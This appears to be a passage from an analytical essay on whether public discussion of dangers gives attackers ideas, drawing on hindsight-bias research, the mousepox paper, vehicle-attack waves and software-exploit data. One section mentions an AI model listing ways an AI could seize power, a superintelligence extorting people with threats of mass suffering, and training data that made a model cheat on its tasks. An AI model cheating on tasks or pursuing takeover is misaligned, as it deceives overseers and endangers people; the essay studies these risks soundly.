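The Linux kernel developers used to ask people to report a flaw privately unless it was already public or trivial to discover, for instance with a scanning tool that anyone could run. Their newer rule, in the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, requires anyone who used AI to find a flaw to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the change in a message quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security list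 almost entirely unmanageable* (2026), writing that bugs detected by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret".

The developers have in effect adopted "somebody else would have found it anyway" as official policy, and they have better grounds for it than anyone in Boyd's collection had, because they see the duplicates arrive. But the policy covers only flaws that people find with AI in code anyone can read, and the developers can usually fix those flaws quickly. Still, it suggests that how someone came by an idea is evidence of how easily others could reach it. If a popular model produced an idea in reply to a simple question, other people who ask will probably get it too, but they probably won't reach an idea that took a specialist months of work with unpublished results.

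### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a more direct test of what attackers could get from public sources. In the Nth Country Experiment, named for the next ("Nth") country to get the bomb, the laboratory tested whether a country with a few capable physicists and no secret information could design a nuclear weapon.

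The three participants, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, were young physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work. They could use anything in the open literature. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment in writing and the laboratory's experts supplied an answer. The work began in 1964 and took about three person-years over two and a half years. According to the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), much of which is still secret, the laboratory's weapons experts judged the design credible.

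This is strong evidence that withholding details gave little protection against trained people willing to spend a few years on the problem, although designing a weapon is a long way from building one. It is no evidence that anyone would have had the idea on their own, because the laboratory gave the participants their goal on the first day. They also knew the goal was achievable, since several countries had already exploded such weapons. To test whether people reach the idea on their own, researchers would need to ask an open question of people who had never heard of the danger and count how many named it.

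Published details of the American bomb project helped Soviet scientists who could have worked them out themselves. Boyd describes the Smyth Report, an unclassified history of the project that the US government released in August 1945. Officials decided that it revealed nothing vital, although the physicist Leo Szilard thought it showed other countries the road they would have to take. Soviet research institutes received 30,000 copies in translation, and the historian Michael Gordin considers it perhaps the most important single American source for the Soviet bomb. Gordin does not claim that the Soviet Union would have failed without the report, but Soviet scientists "would have had to write a guidebook of their own".

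### Attackers who can ask an AI for ideas

People who want to do harm but can't think of a method can now ask an AI model for one. A commenter on *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, a forum thread from the GPT-4 era, asked that model for ways an AI system could seize power over humanity and posted its list as proof that it could already come up with plenty. This is weak evidence, since the suggestions were general and the question, like the instructions at Livermore, supplied the goal. But a person with a grievance already has a goal of sorts, and asking a model how to achieve it takes much less inventiveness than thinking of a method.

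Access to a capable model therefore raises λ, especially for people who are capable but uninventive. In the hypothetical example, raising their λ to 0.5 almost eliminated the danger that discussion adds. But discussion would add less danger only because the group would be much more dangerous without it, with the expected number of attempts rising from 0.18 to 0.99.

The reduction also applies only to attackers who ask a model and get an answer. Some would never ask, and some models refuse. If half of the group used AI in this way and half did not, discussion would still add half as many attempts through them as it did before. (Models can also help people carry out an attack, which raises k.)

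AI may make the first premise easier to test. It would be hard to survey terrorists, but a researcher can ask a model the same neutral question hundreds of times and count how often it mentions a particular danger. The result would show how available the idea is to people who use that model. Because models learn from what people publish, it would not show how available the idea would have been if nobody had discussed it.

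The argument for openness is strongest when the adversary is an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more intelligent than any human. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a forum post, responds to people who worry that discussing certain threats might "give an ASI ideas" and lead it to extort concessions by threatening to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. The post argues that a superintelligence could hardly fail to think of this, because threatening what people care about is an ancient practice, familiar to every drug cartel and authoritarian state. It adds that ordinary threats would take fewer resources and work on more people. *Self censoring on AI x-risk discussions*, another post, similarly argues that it would be arrogant for its writer to suppose that a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity had missed anything the writer could think of.

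The inference that a superintelligence would think of an idea anyway is much better than the one Andy Bowers made about airport security, because a superintelligence is by definition better than the speaker at coming up with ideas. It would also come up with them quickly, so hearing one from a human would save it little time.

*ASI Already Knows About Torture* adds that a superintelligence will have read the whole internet. This is a reason not to worry about repeating old ideas, but it does not justify publishing new ones, because the system would read those too. The stronger argument is that a superintelligence could think of such ideas itself.

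Published text may also affect what AI systems are inclined to do, as well as what they know. *Consider keeping your threat models private* raises this concern, citing experiments by the AI company Anthropic. Training a model on documents that said Anthropic's model Claude often cheats on its tasks changed the model's behaviour, even though the documents gave no instructions for cheating. The post recommends limiting public discussion of AI threats that are highly novel, non-obvious or especially catastrophic, and sharing the rest openly. The experiments used up to 150 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), and further training could reduce the effect, so a single article probably has very little influence. But the concern would remain even if a system were intelligent enough to think of every idea by itself, because it is about the system's inclinations.

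## Why ideas look obvious once they have been stated

Few people who describe a danger in public count how often others reach the same idea. They usually judge by how obvious it seems to them. Because they already know the idea, they are prone to hindsight bias and to what economists call the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining how a question looks to someone who lacks information we have. Both problems apply to the claim that attackers would have thought of an idea anyway, because it is a claim about other people's minds.

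In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards. Someone who starts at the exit sees few of the wrong turns that would tempt a person coming from the entrance. Ideas for attacks are probably similar. If we start from the idea, we can easily find the facts that lead to it, but someone who starts from the facts could go in many other directions.

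### Fischhoff's experiments

Fischhoff ran three experiments with students at Israeli universities. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the outcome. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so most read a false one.

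Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who also read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading a false report that the Gurkhas had won also raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory, from 21% to 38%.

In the other two experiments, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to ignore it.

| What students who had read an ending estimated | Students in the experiment | Cases in which the ending raised the estimate | Average change |
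|---|---|---|---|
| How likely each outcome was | 367 | 24 of 24 | +10.8 points |
| What they would have answered without the ending | 80 | 13 of 16 | +9.2 points |
| What other students, who had no ending, did answer | 94 | 14 of 16 | +8.7 points |

The students in the last row were closest to the position of someone deciding whether to publish. They knew that the others had not seen the ending, but still attributed much of their own hindsight to them. Fischhoff thinks they guessed by asking what they themselves would have said. That may be reasonable when one student is guessing about another, but a terrorist is much less similar to a biologist or journalist who guesses this way.

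Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, with 890 people, the average effect was 0.60 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who knew the outcome would give it a higher probability than a random person who didn't about 66% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and their pooled estimate of 0.12 corresponds to about 53%. (Both failed replications also looked at depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent.) Researchers have found hindsight bias with many other methods, so its existence isn't in much doubt, but its size evidently varies a lot.

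Even a modest bias can matter. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. Suppose the same is true of ideas for attacks. A speaker who feels 95% sure that a given attacker would find an idea should then be only about 90% sure. The chance that the attacker would miss it is nearly twice what the speaker thinks, so the danger that discussion adds through that attacker is also nearly twice as large. For a speaker who puts the chance of discovery at 20%, the same correction raises the chance of a miss only from 80% to 89%. Speakers therefore underestimate the added danger by the largest factor when they feel surest, which is also when they are most likely to call discussion harmless.

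Fischhoff also found that the less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more a report that it had happened raised the probability people assigned to it. If ideas follow the same pattern, the bias is strongest for the most original ones.

However, Fischhoff's experiments measured how likely people judged an outcome to be, not whether they would have thought of it themselves. Even the students who weren't told the ending were given a list of four possible outcomes, and attackers are given no such list.

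### Predictable results and obvious inventions

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, examined scientific results rather than historical events. People read how researchers had set up a study. Some also learned the result, while others considered it only as a possibility. In three experiments, those who had learned the result tended to believe that they had known it all along. They were less surprised by it and thought it more likely to recur if the study were repeated. Asking them to explain how the opposite could have happened reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Other researchers later repeated the first experiment with 608 people, and FORRT's entry on that paper lists this as a successful replication, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

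Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, found little hindsight bias in two similar experiments, one with 112 online workers and one with 166 psychology students. But everyone in those experiments had to explain an alternative result before saying how surprising the real one was, and the researchers suspect that this removed the bias. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they used to think might reduce it. So remembering that the bias exists probably isn't enough to correct for it. A speaker could also write down what else the same facts might have suggested.

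Patent law constantly faces this problem. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious, at the time, to a person with ordinary skill in the field, but judges and juries decide this after they have seen the invention. The law professor Gregory Mandel tested mock jurors in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006). They all read about a technical problem and what people in the field already knew, and some also read about the invention that solved it. In one scenario, about a quarter of those who had not seen the invention thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with about three quarters of those who had.

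The change in Mandel's study is much larger than Fischhoff's ten points, but the two are on different scales, because Mandel counted people who said yes and Fischhoff averaged probabilities. Mandel's jurors also did not have to invent anything, so the study shows how strongly knowing a solution changes opinions about it but does not measure how many people would have found it themselves.

### The mousepox paper

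In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper on a mouse virus they had modified. The modified virus killed even vaccinated mice. Some readers feared that somebody could use the finding to make a human disease more dangerous. People on different sides then made three claims about how obvious the finding was.

The researchers said the result surprised them. They knew best what they had expected, although scientists who have made something dangerous by accident also have a reason to stress that they did not foresee it. If we believe them, at least some experts working on this very virus had missed the danger.

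Other scientists at the same institution wrote that the result could have been predicted. Lewis and colleagues recount that these scientists concluded nobody should have attempted the work, so they were not using predictability to defend publication. Slovic and Fischhoff had described almost exactly this complaint in 1977, in which observers call a result highly predictable and the study therefore unnecessary. The critics may still have been right, since they knew the field and an expert can have good reasons for calling a result predictable even after seeing it. But even if somebody could have predicted the result, it doesn't follow that anybody did, and the critics wrote after it had been published.

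A panel of the US National Academies later defended publication, partly on the ground that the information was already in the literature. Readers can check that claim against earlier papers without guessing what anyone would have thought. It can be true even though the researchers were genuinely surprised, because the relevant facts may have been in print for years without the people working on the virus putting them together. An attacker with access to the same papers might not have put them together either.

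The Australian government thought publication was safer for a different reason. It worried that another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without considering how dangerous the result could be. This assumes that competent scientists would not see the danger themselves. Anyone who uses both the government's reason and the panel's has to explain why the existing literature would have been enough for an attacker but not for a virologist.

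They could answer that attackers look for ways to make a virus worse, while most virologists are thinking about other things. That's plausible, but it's a claim about what attackers look for, and it needs its own evidence. Lewis and colleagues, however, think the mousepox insight gives a motivated attacker much more of what they need than the botulinum sequence did, so the case for disclosing it may have to be correspondingly stronger.

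### The forecasts of 11 September

Several people had predicted the use of an airliner as a missile before the attacks of 11 September 2001, though Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, said shortly afterwards that she didn't think anybody could have. Boyd notes that people soon found more than a dozen earlier references to the possibility. A 1999 report had speculated about al-Qaeda crashing an aircraft into the Pentagon.

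The people who found those references knew what to look for, so the references don't show that the idea was obvious. Suppose that before 2001 analysts had written about 200 kinds of attack, each about a dozen times. Whichever one then happened, a search of the archives would have turned up about a dozen warnings, and they would have looked impressive. To know whether this idea stood out, we would have to count the forecasts of attacks that never happened, and nobody has much reason to look for those.

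So many attack scenarios were published in the years after 2001 that one group of writers, whom Boyd quotes, blamed thousands of monkeys at typewriters in a basement. If an attack on livestock or the electricity grid happened tomorrow, somebody would find an article that had described it years before. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter making the same point about the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Before the event, it was one of many signals with conflicting meanings.

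A dozen references show that some analysts had the idea and that anyone who read them could have learned it. The references are much weaker evidence of how likely a particular person was to think of it alone, and the argument for openness depends on that likelihood.

The hijackers' leaders did have the idea, but if we look only at attacks that happened, we will always find that the attackers had thought of them, because groups that never had the idea leave no attack to study.

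One judgement of how obvious the idea was dates from before 2001. If Marvin Cetron's story about the State Department and his 1994 prediction is accurate, people who could not know what was coming thought the idea was valuable and not at all obvious. They may have been wrong about whether it was obvious to al-Qaeda. But other references to the idea were in circulation, so the fact that al-Qaeda eventually had it does not settle whether it needed help.

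Hindsight can also be unfair to people who speak openly. If an attack resembles an earlier article, the article will look like a blueprint and its writer will look reckless, even if the attackers never read it. The resemblance is no stronger evidence that the article caused the attack than that the idea was obvious.

### Finding out beforehand

Some ideas really are obvious, so an advocate of openness who calls a particular idea obvious may be right, even if the judgement is biased and the feeling of obviousness proves nothing. Finding out what people think of before they hear the idea would settle the question.

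The simplest way to test whether an idea is obvious is to ask people who haven't heard it. Andy Bowers could have asked 30 frequent flyers how somebody on the No-Fly List might get onto a plane, and counted how many mentioned his loophole. The question has to be open-ended, because a list of possible answers would give the idea away. It should also say as little as possible about the target and the method, because a researcher who asks how someone might attack a particular thing has already done part of the thinking for the respondents.

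A high count would be strong evidence for the advocate. If ten of the 30 thought of the loophole within a few minutes, a group would very probably have found it after months on the problem. This assumes that the group was considering airliners at all, and attackers may not consider the same options as survey respondents. A low count is harder to interpret. Even if none of the 30 mentioned the loophole, the true share among people like them could be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 people, none of whom mentioned it. Attackers also have more time and a stronger motive than respondents do. The test is therefore better for confirming that an idea is obvious than for showing that it is not.

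Counting how many people suggest a danger unprompted is a way to measure how obvious it is without asking about it. Boyd mentions the security expert Bruce Schneier's contest, which invites the public to invent "movie-plot" threats that are ridiculous but plausible. If 40 people sent in the same plot without seeing one another's entries, that plot would be easy to think of, at least for people who enjoy such contests. If the entries were public as they arrived, the count would mean much less, for the same reason that waves of interest inflate the rediscovery of software flaws.

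A collection like this can also give a rough idea of how much it has missed. Suppose 200 people send one plot each, and 80 of them send a plot that nobody else sent. A rule that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out puts the chance that the next plot will be new at about 80 in 200, or 40%. With that much still missing, an idea's absence from the collection would be weak evidence that it was hard to think of. The collection could also be dangerous itself, because it would gather many ideas in one place and show which were rare.

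Researchers can ask colleagues to predict a scientific finding before hearing the result, but the predictions need to be in writing because memory is unreliable. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied people who had estimated, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events were during the visits. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not. A scientist who sincerely recalls expecting a dangerous result may be making the same mistake.

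The mousepox researchers could have described their modification to other virologists and asked what it would do before revealing the result. If most had foreseen it, this would have proved the critics right that the result was predictable. But it would only have shown that virologists could predict the result once someone had described the modification to them, whereas an attacker would have to think of the modification first. A register of forecasts would also have to keep the ones that failed, or people could later search it for the one that came true, as they did after 11 September.

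AI offers a newer way to test whether an idea was obvious before it was stated. Current models have learned from public discussion of known dangers, but a model trained only on earlier text would not have seen that discussion. He, Lv and colleagues built such models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), using only text available at each date, so that they could test financial predictions without the model having already seen the outcomes. Patent examiners could in principle do something similar. They could take a model trained only on text from before the application, give it the problem but not the invention, ask for solutions many times, and count how often the invention appears.

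If such a model often proposed an attack when asked a neutral question, we could conclude that the idea followed fairly easily from what was already in print. This would support the kind of claim that the academy panel made about mousepox. But a model can combine papers from fields that no single person reads together, so its success would not show that a terrorist with a few books would have made the connection. Failure would be hard to interpret too, because a model trained on a restricted collection of older text may be worse at thinking than the people it stands in for. A few misdated documents in the collection could give the answer away. The person writing the question could also hint at the answer without meaning to, so the writer should be someone who has never heard the idea.

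A speaker who has not yet published an idea can simply put the neutral question to a current model, which cannot have learned from an unpublished article. If the danger never appears in the model's answers, the speaker should check whether the model refused to answer before taking its absence as a sign that the idea is hard to find.

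## How attackers choose their methods

Asking people or models for ideas can show how easily an idea comes to mind, but most people who answer will never attack anyone. The argument for openness also assumes that the attackers who matter are the serious ones, and "serious" usually implies someone who looks for the best available method and finds it. Past attacks give some reason to doubt that attackers work this way.

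### Methods that lay unused

People who argue that attackers can be good at carrying out a plan but bad at thinking of one usually cite two histories. The first is that of vehicle attacks. People have driven cars and lorries for more than a century, and the anarchists who bombed a Paris café in 1894 and Wall Street in 1920 were willing to kill bystanders, but deliberate vehicle attacks on crowds became common only in the 2010s. The second is that of medicine tampering. Shops had sold medicine in easily opened packets for decades without any well-known attack of this kind before 1982, when somebody tampered with packets of Tylenol, an American painkiller, and seven people died. Many imitations followed, hundreds by one count.

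Miller and Hayward (2019), in *‘I did my bit’*, catalogued 125 vehicle attacks from 1999 to 2017. They found scattered cases in different parts of the world long before the method became common, including attacks by both Palestinians and Israeli settlers as early as 2001. In the early 2000s, journalists and bloggers also asked publicly why terrorists did not use several methods this simple, and no attacks visibly followed. Vehicle attacks took more than ten years to spread, even though some attackers and some of the public had already thought of them.

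Both histories are also memorable because the method eventually spread. Boyd gives an example of one that didn't. In October 2002, two snipers killed ten people in and around Washington, D.C., and frightened the whole region. Commentators often called the attacks an ideal template for terrorists, but nobody had copied them when Boyd was writing more than eight years later. Almost every adult in the country had heard about the killings, so potential imitators can't have lacked the idea.

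### One record, two explanations

A method may be rarely used because few people have thought of it, or because many have but almost none of them want to use it. Suppose 1,000 people might commit some kind of attack, and on average one of them uses a particular method every ten years.

| Why the method is rare | People who have the idea | Share of those who act on it | Attacks in ten years | Attacks if all 1,000 had the idea |
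|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ideas | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Lack of interest | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The two rows show the same record until somebody publicises the method, and then they differ a hundredfold. A low number of past attacks is therefore compatible with discussion being either harmless or disastrous. To find out which it is, we have to look at what happened after a large audience heard of a method.

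The Washington shootings fit the second row better than the first. They don't rule out some danger, because even if the true average had been three copycat attacks in eight years, there was about a 5% chance of seeing none.

Speculation by journalists and bloggers in the early 2000s is much weaker evidence. In the invented example with three types of attacker, discussion added an average of 0.26 attempts over ten years, which would mean no additional attempts about 77% of the time. We would therefore usually see no visible harm from earlier speculation whether or not it raised the risk, especially if few potential attackers were reading.

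### Suggestions and successes

Old methods may also spread suddenly because people copy what has worked rather than what has only been suggested. Attackers who want attention cannot know whether an untried method will get them any, but after 1982 they knew that tampering with medicine could frighten an entire country. On this view, the dangerous information was the news that somebody had done it and that people were talking about it widely, which an essay describing the possibility could not have provided.

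Vehicle attacks offer a partial test, because al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula recommended them in its magazine in 2010. The first high-profile cases in Western cities came more than four years later. Islamic State's magazine took up the subject in November 2016, four months after Europe's deadliest vehicle attack, in Nice. Miller and Hayward conclude that the articles promoted, rather than caused, a wave already under way. They suspect the 2010 article was itself inspired by an attack at an American university in 2006.

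The suggestion in the 2010 article seems to have achieved little for years, even though it came from an organisation its readers admired. But it may not have had many readers. By one estimate, fewer than 1,000 British internet addresses downloaded the article, while later issues of the same magazine, which did not discuss vehicles, had almost 55,000 British downloads in three months. The article is therefore a poor guide to what a suggestion with a large audience would do.

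Publicised attacks have had much quicker effects. In December 2014 a man injured 11 people with a van in Dijon. Within a day another man, with a history of petty crime, alcoholism and mental illness, drove into shoppers at a Christmas market in Nantes. The authorities found no political or religious motive and believed that the news from Dijon had directly inspired him, which makes him a clear example of a capable but uninventive attacker.

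Attackers have also copied methods across political lines. In June 2017, Islamic State supporters drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge. Sixteen days later, a man who wanted revenge drove a van into Muslims outside a London mosque. His sister said he had never been interested in terrorism.

### What the waves can and cannot show

The rise of Islamic State might explain the wave even if nobody had learned anything new. The group welcomed cheap, indiscriminate attacks that al-Qaeda may have thought too unimpressive to be worth a supporter's life, and it was unusually good at attracting followers in Europe. In the formula for added attempts, this would raise N and k without changing how many people have the idea.

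This is probably part of the answer, but the attacks of 2017 don't fit it very well. Miller and Hayward counted 42 that year.

| Attackers or motive in 2017 | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Palestinians in Israel and the West Bank | 10 |
| Jihadists | 10 |
| No clear motive, mental illness or a wish to die | 9 |
| Earlier quarrels or disputes | 5 |
| Hostility to protesters | 4 |
| Revenge against Muslims | 4 |

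Jihadists account for fewer than a third of the 32 attacks outside Israel and the West Bank. The rest came from people Islamic State had not recruited, some of whom hated it. These numbers are somewhat uncertain because the main terrorism database that Miller and Hayward used did not yet cover 2017 and leaves out attacks without a political motive. They filled the gaps partly by searching the news, and journalists are more likely to report a minor incident, and to call it an attack, once the subject is in the headlines.

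Miller and Hayward also discuss the theory that better security at airports and public buildings pushed attackers towards simpler methods. They see some merit in it but point out that governments had been adding such protections since the 1970s, so the theory doesn't easily explain why the change came when it did.

The earlier wave of vehicle attacks, in Israel and the West Bank in 2015, is better evidence for a change in willingness. Those attacks rose as part of a wider outbreak of violence by individuals, many of whom used knives. Everyone already knows that a knife is a weapon, so if knife attacks rose at the same time, something other than a new idea must have driven much of the increase. Imitation could still have influenced which weapon each person chose.

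Miller and Hayward cite work by Towers and colleagues, who found that one mass killing or school shooting in the United States raises the probability of another for about 13 days. Nearly every American already knows that such shootings happen, and people don't forget an idea after two weeks, so the effect must come mostly from attention, emotion or example. This is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

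Miller and Hayward explain such waves using the work of Gabriel Tarde, a nineteenth-century French social theorist who thought imitation was the basic process of social life. They think an act can have an appeal of its own to people with quite different motives. This describes the pattern well but doesn't explain how one attack leads to another. The driver in Nantes may have learned from the Dijon attack that the method existed, that it would get on the news, or simply that somebody else had gone through with it, and we can't tell which from the dates of the attacks.

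A writer who describes an attack that has never happened can give readers the idea, but not the example of someone who succeeded with it. Copycat cases are therefore good evidence about the danger of reporting real attacks, but they probably exaggerate the danger of discussing hypothetical ones.

### Methods that groups knew and left alone

Organised groups have more time to think than a man who acts within a day of watching the news, but research suggests that they seldom invent much either. Dolnik's *Terrorist Innovation* (2016) describes most of what terrorists do as emulation and adaptation, with improvements in small steps. Dass, writing for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, finds that groups rarely invent a wholly new technology or method. A summary of Dass's work in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that they often copy tactics that worked for others, and that a group's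 goals, leadership, ideology and technical capacity all affect what it adopts.

Groups may be able to invent new methods of attack even if they rarely do. Most armies and companies also stay with what works until they have a reason to change, and a group that is satisfied with its present methods may already have thought of several others.

The best-studied case is the spread of suicide attacks. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) examines why some groups adopted them and others did not. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, but it still sent people to learn from Hezbollah before its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa. It did this even though it rejected Hezbollah's theology and Hezbollah had not carried out a suicide attack for years. Osama bin Laden reportedly told the people he sent to study one particular attack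 from 1983, so al-Qaeda's leaders already had the idea. They sought practical knowledge that news reports had not given them.

The Palestine Liberation Organization, the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA were among the world's most experienced terrorist organisations when suicide attacks began in the early 1980s. They must have heard of the method, which was on front pages around the world, but none of them adopted it in the following years. According to *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), published by the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, of these groups only Fatah, the largest faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization, ever did, and it took almost two decades.

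Horowitz's explanation is that suicide attacks cost little money but require a group to change how it recruits and trains, which established groups find hard. Among religiously motivated groups, he found that very young ones were likely to adopt suicide attacks and that the probability fell sharply with a group's age.

Gilli and Gilli re-examined the case in *The spread of military innovations* and argue that the theory fails once they correct problems in the research design. They think groups adopted suicide bombing when they needed a way to hurt a technologically superior enemy. In a later exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they add that a group's size is a better measure of its flexibility than its age. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* offers a third account, in which a collectivist culture makes it easier to recruit people willing to die.

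These explanations are disputed, but all of them concern why groups that had heard of a method did or did not use it, and none relies on ignorance. Organised groups evidently often lack the interest or capacity to use well-known methods, which favours the argument for openness. For example, the Provisional IRA would have learned nothing in 1990 from being told that suicide attacks were possible.

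Public information also seems to explain only part of how suicide bombing spread. *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns* traced the method from 1981 to 2000 and found that it moved between groups that already had social ties. According to Horowitz, Hezbollah trained Hamas members in person after Israel expelled them to Lebanon in 1992, but Hamas also took inspiration from reports about the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. So published accounts did sometimes spread the method between groups, at least when they described something that had already worked.

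However, all this research tracks an attack method that became famous, so it can show that groups pass over ideas they have, but it provides very little evidence about ideas they never had. For those, we depend on occasional documents, such as the al-Zawahiri memo about weapons that al-Qaeda had overlooked.

### What attackers do with published software flaws

Computer security has far more data, since attackers exploit hundreds of flaws and antivirus programs record many of the attempts. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws, from 2008 to 2011, that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them publicly. On average, the attacks had gone on for 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

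In all 18 cases, some attacker already knew about the flaw before it became public. Most of these attackers used their flaw sparingly, and in 15 cases the early attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Once the flaws were public, many more attackers began using them. Someone who had defended disclosure because serious attackers already knew about the flaws would have badly misjudged its consequences.

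The size of the increase is unreliable, however. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so part of the rise could come from the change of method. Disclosure also gave attackers more than an idea. Public databases recorded the date when working attack code appeared for only four of the flaws, and in each case it was within a day of disclosure. Open discussion, as the term is used here, excludes such instructions.

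The 18 flaws were also unusual because attackers had already found them worth using. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives figures for about 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, there was evidence that attackers had exploited about 1,600 of them, or 1.6%. Attackers were already using roughly 700 of those when they were published, so fewer than 1% of the published flaws were first seen in use afterwards. Some attacks go unnoticed, so the true share is higher, but the great majority of published flaws seem to attract no attacks.

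Mosk also looked at how attackers responded when the number of disclosures suddenly jumped. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws, so they could repair their own products. Their disclosures rose by two thirds or more compared with those of 26 other large firms outside China. If attackers used a fixed share of the flaws made public, attacks should have risen by about as much.

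As far as Mosk can tell, attackers did not exploit more flaws when these firms began disclosing more of them. Before and after the change, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the firms' newly published flaws a month within three months of publication. The additional flaws looked no less dangerous, since a standard scoring system gave them the same predicted chance of exploitation as earlier ones. Public attack code also increased in step with the disclosures. Mosk thinks this is to be expected if attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that promise the best return.

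The numbers are small, and Mosk says they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. They also cover only the first three months after each disclosure. Still, they support a version of the saturation argument, that attackers who already have thousands of flaws to choose from gain little from another average one.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) used a European Union database of exploited flaws and found that, among recent ones, the typical time from publication to known exploitation has shrunk to days. That figure covers only flaws that attackers used, so it doesn't mean that a newly published flaw is likely to be attacked. The timing is also doubtful. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined the dates for 3,756 exploited flaws and found that 2,401 were the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the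 first attack. Only 875 came from direct observation, such as a decoy computer that detected an attack.

Bilge and Dumitras seem to show that disclosure can be disastrous, while Mosk seems to show that it makes little difference. Both can be true if attackers choose from a list of options and change their behaviour only when a new option is better than what they have. Hardly any new options are better, but a flaw that skilled attackers have been exploiting for ten months is, so disclosing it to other attackers could be disastrous.

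If people who plan physical attacks choose in a similar way, an organisation with 200 ideas gains little from one more unless it is better than the rest, while someone with no ideas gains much more from their first. A danger grave enough for experts to warn the public about may well be more useful to an attacker than most of the ideas the organisation already has.

### Serious attackers and inventive attackers

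People sometimes explain the neglect of simple methods by saying that few terrorists try to do as much harm as possible, and there is decent evidence for this. Perry, Hasisi and Perry (summarised by Miller and Hayward) studied 62 vehicle attacks by individuals in Israel and the West Bank between 2000 and early 2016. Only 14.5% of the attackers had taken part in terrorism before, and many used politics to hide or justify a personal grievance. Israeli security services believed that some attackers in that period mainly wanted to die, for reasons such as debt or a forced marriage, and to be remembered as martyrs.

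Evidence that attackers don't much care how many people die gives advocates of openness some support, since a more harmful method is of little use to such attackers. But it undermines the claim that attackers would have thought of the idea anyway, because people who aren't looking for the most harmful method seldom find it. Lack of interest in methods is one cause of lack of ideas, so evidence that attackers are uninterested doesn't necessarily show that they already have the ideas.

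This also makes it risky to dismiss such people as not serious. The man in Nantes had no organisation, no cause and apparently no plan until the day before, and he injured ten people. "Serious" can mean committed, able or inventive, and the argument for openness depends on attackers being all three. Al-Qaeda in the 1990s was committed and able but sent its people abroad to copy somebody else. The Provisional IRA was all three, by most accounts, and still passed over a method that others were using. If "serious" means only willing and able to kill, we can't infer from it what an attacker has thought of.

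When attackers don't use a method that everybody has heard of, ignorance can't be the reason, so the evidence points fairly clearly to a lack of interest. The evidence barely separates lack of ideas from lack of interest for little-known methods, which are the ones a speaker might actually give away.

Asking attackers how they chose their methods would help. Many of the people who hijacked airliners around 1970 said in prison interviews that news footage of earlier hijackings had intrigued them. But their memories may be no better than those of Fischhoff's subjects, and an attacker may prefer to claim an idea as his own. Diaries and internet searches from before an attack would be better evidence, because they could show whether the attacker had searched for a method or had come across one and stopped looking.

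## Whether the idea or the execution holds attackers back

Somebody who has heard of a method and wants to use it may still be unable to. This gives people who discuss dangers openly a separate defence. They can concede that some attackers would never have thought of the idea, but argue that hearing it helps those attackers little because carrying it out is the hard part. In the formula for added attempts, this means that k, the chance that somebody who has the idea can and will act on it, is tiny. People made this kind of argument for releasing the report on mirror bacteria.

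### Schneier's contest

In April 2006 Bruce Schneier held a movie-plot contest, inviting readers of his blog to invent an attack for 20 to 30 unskilled people with about $500,000 to spend. The post had 782 comments by the end of the month. Some people e-mailed to accuse him of giving terrorists ideas, and others had ideas they thought too terrifying to post. In *The Scariest Terror Threat of All*, Schneier (2006) replied that both groups wrongly assumed that attacks are easy and that terrorists need only a few good ideas. Good ideas are "a dime a dozen", he wrote, and "The hard part is execution." He explained that willing recruits are hard to find, plans are hard to coordinate, and people make mistakes.

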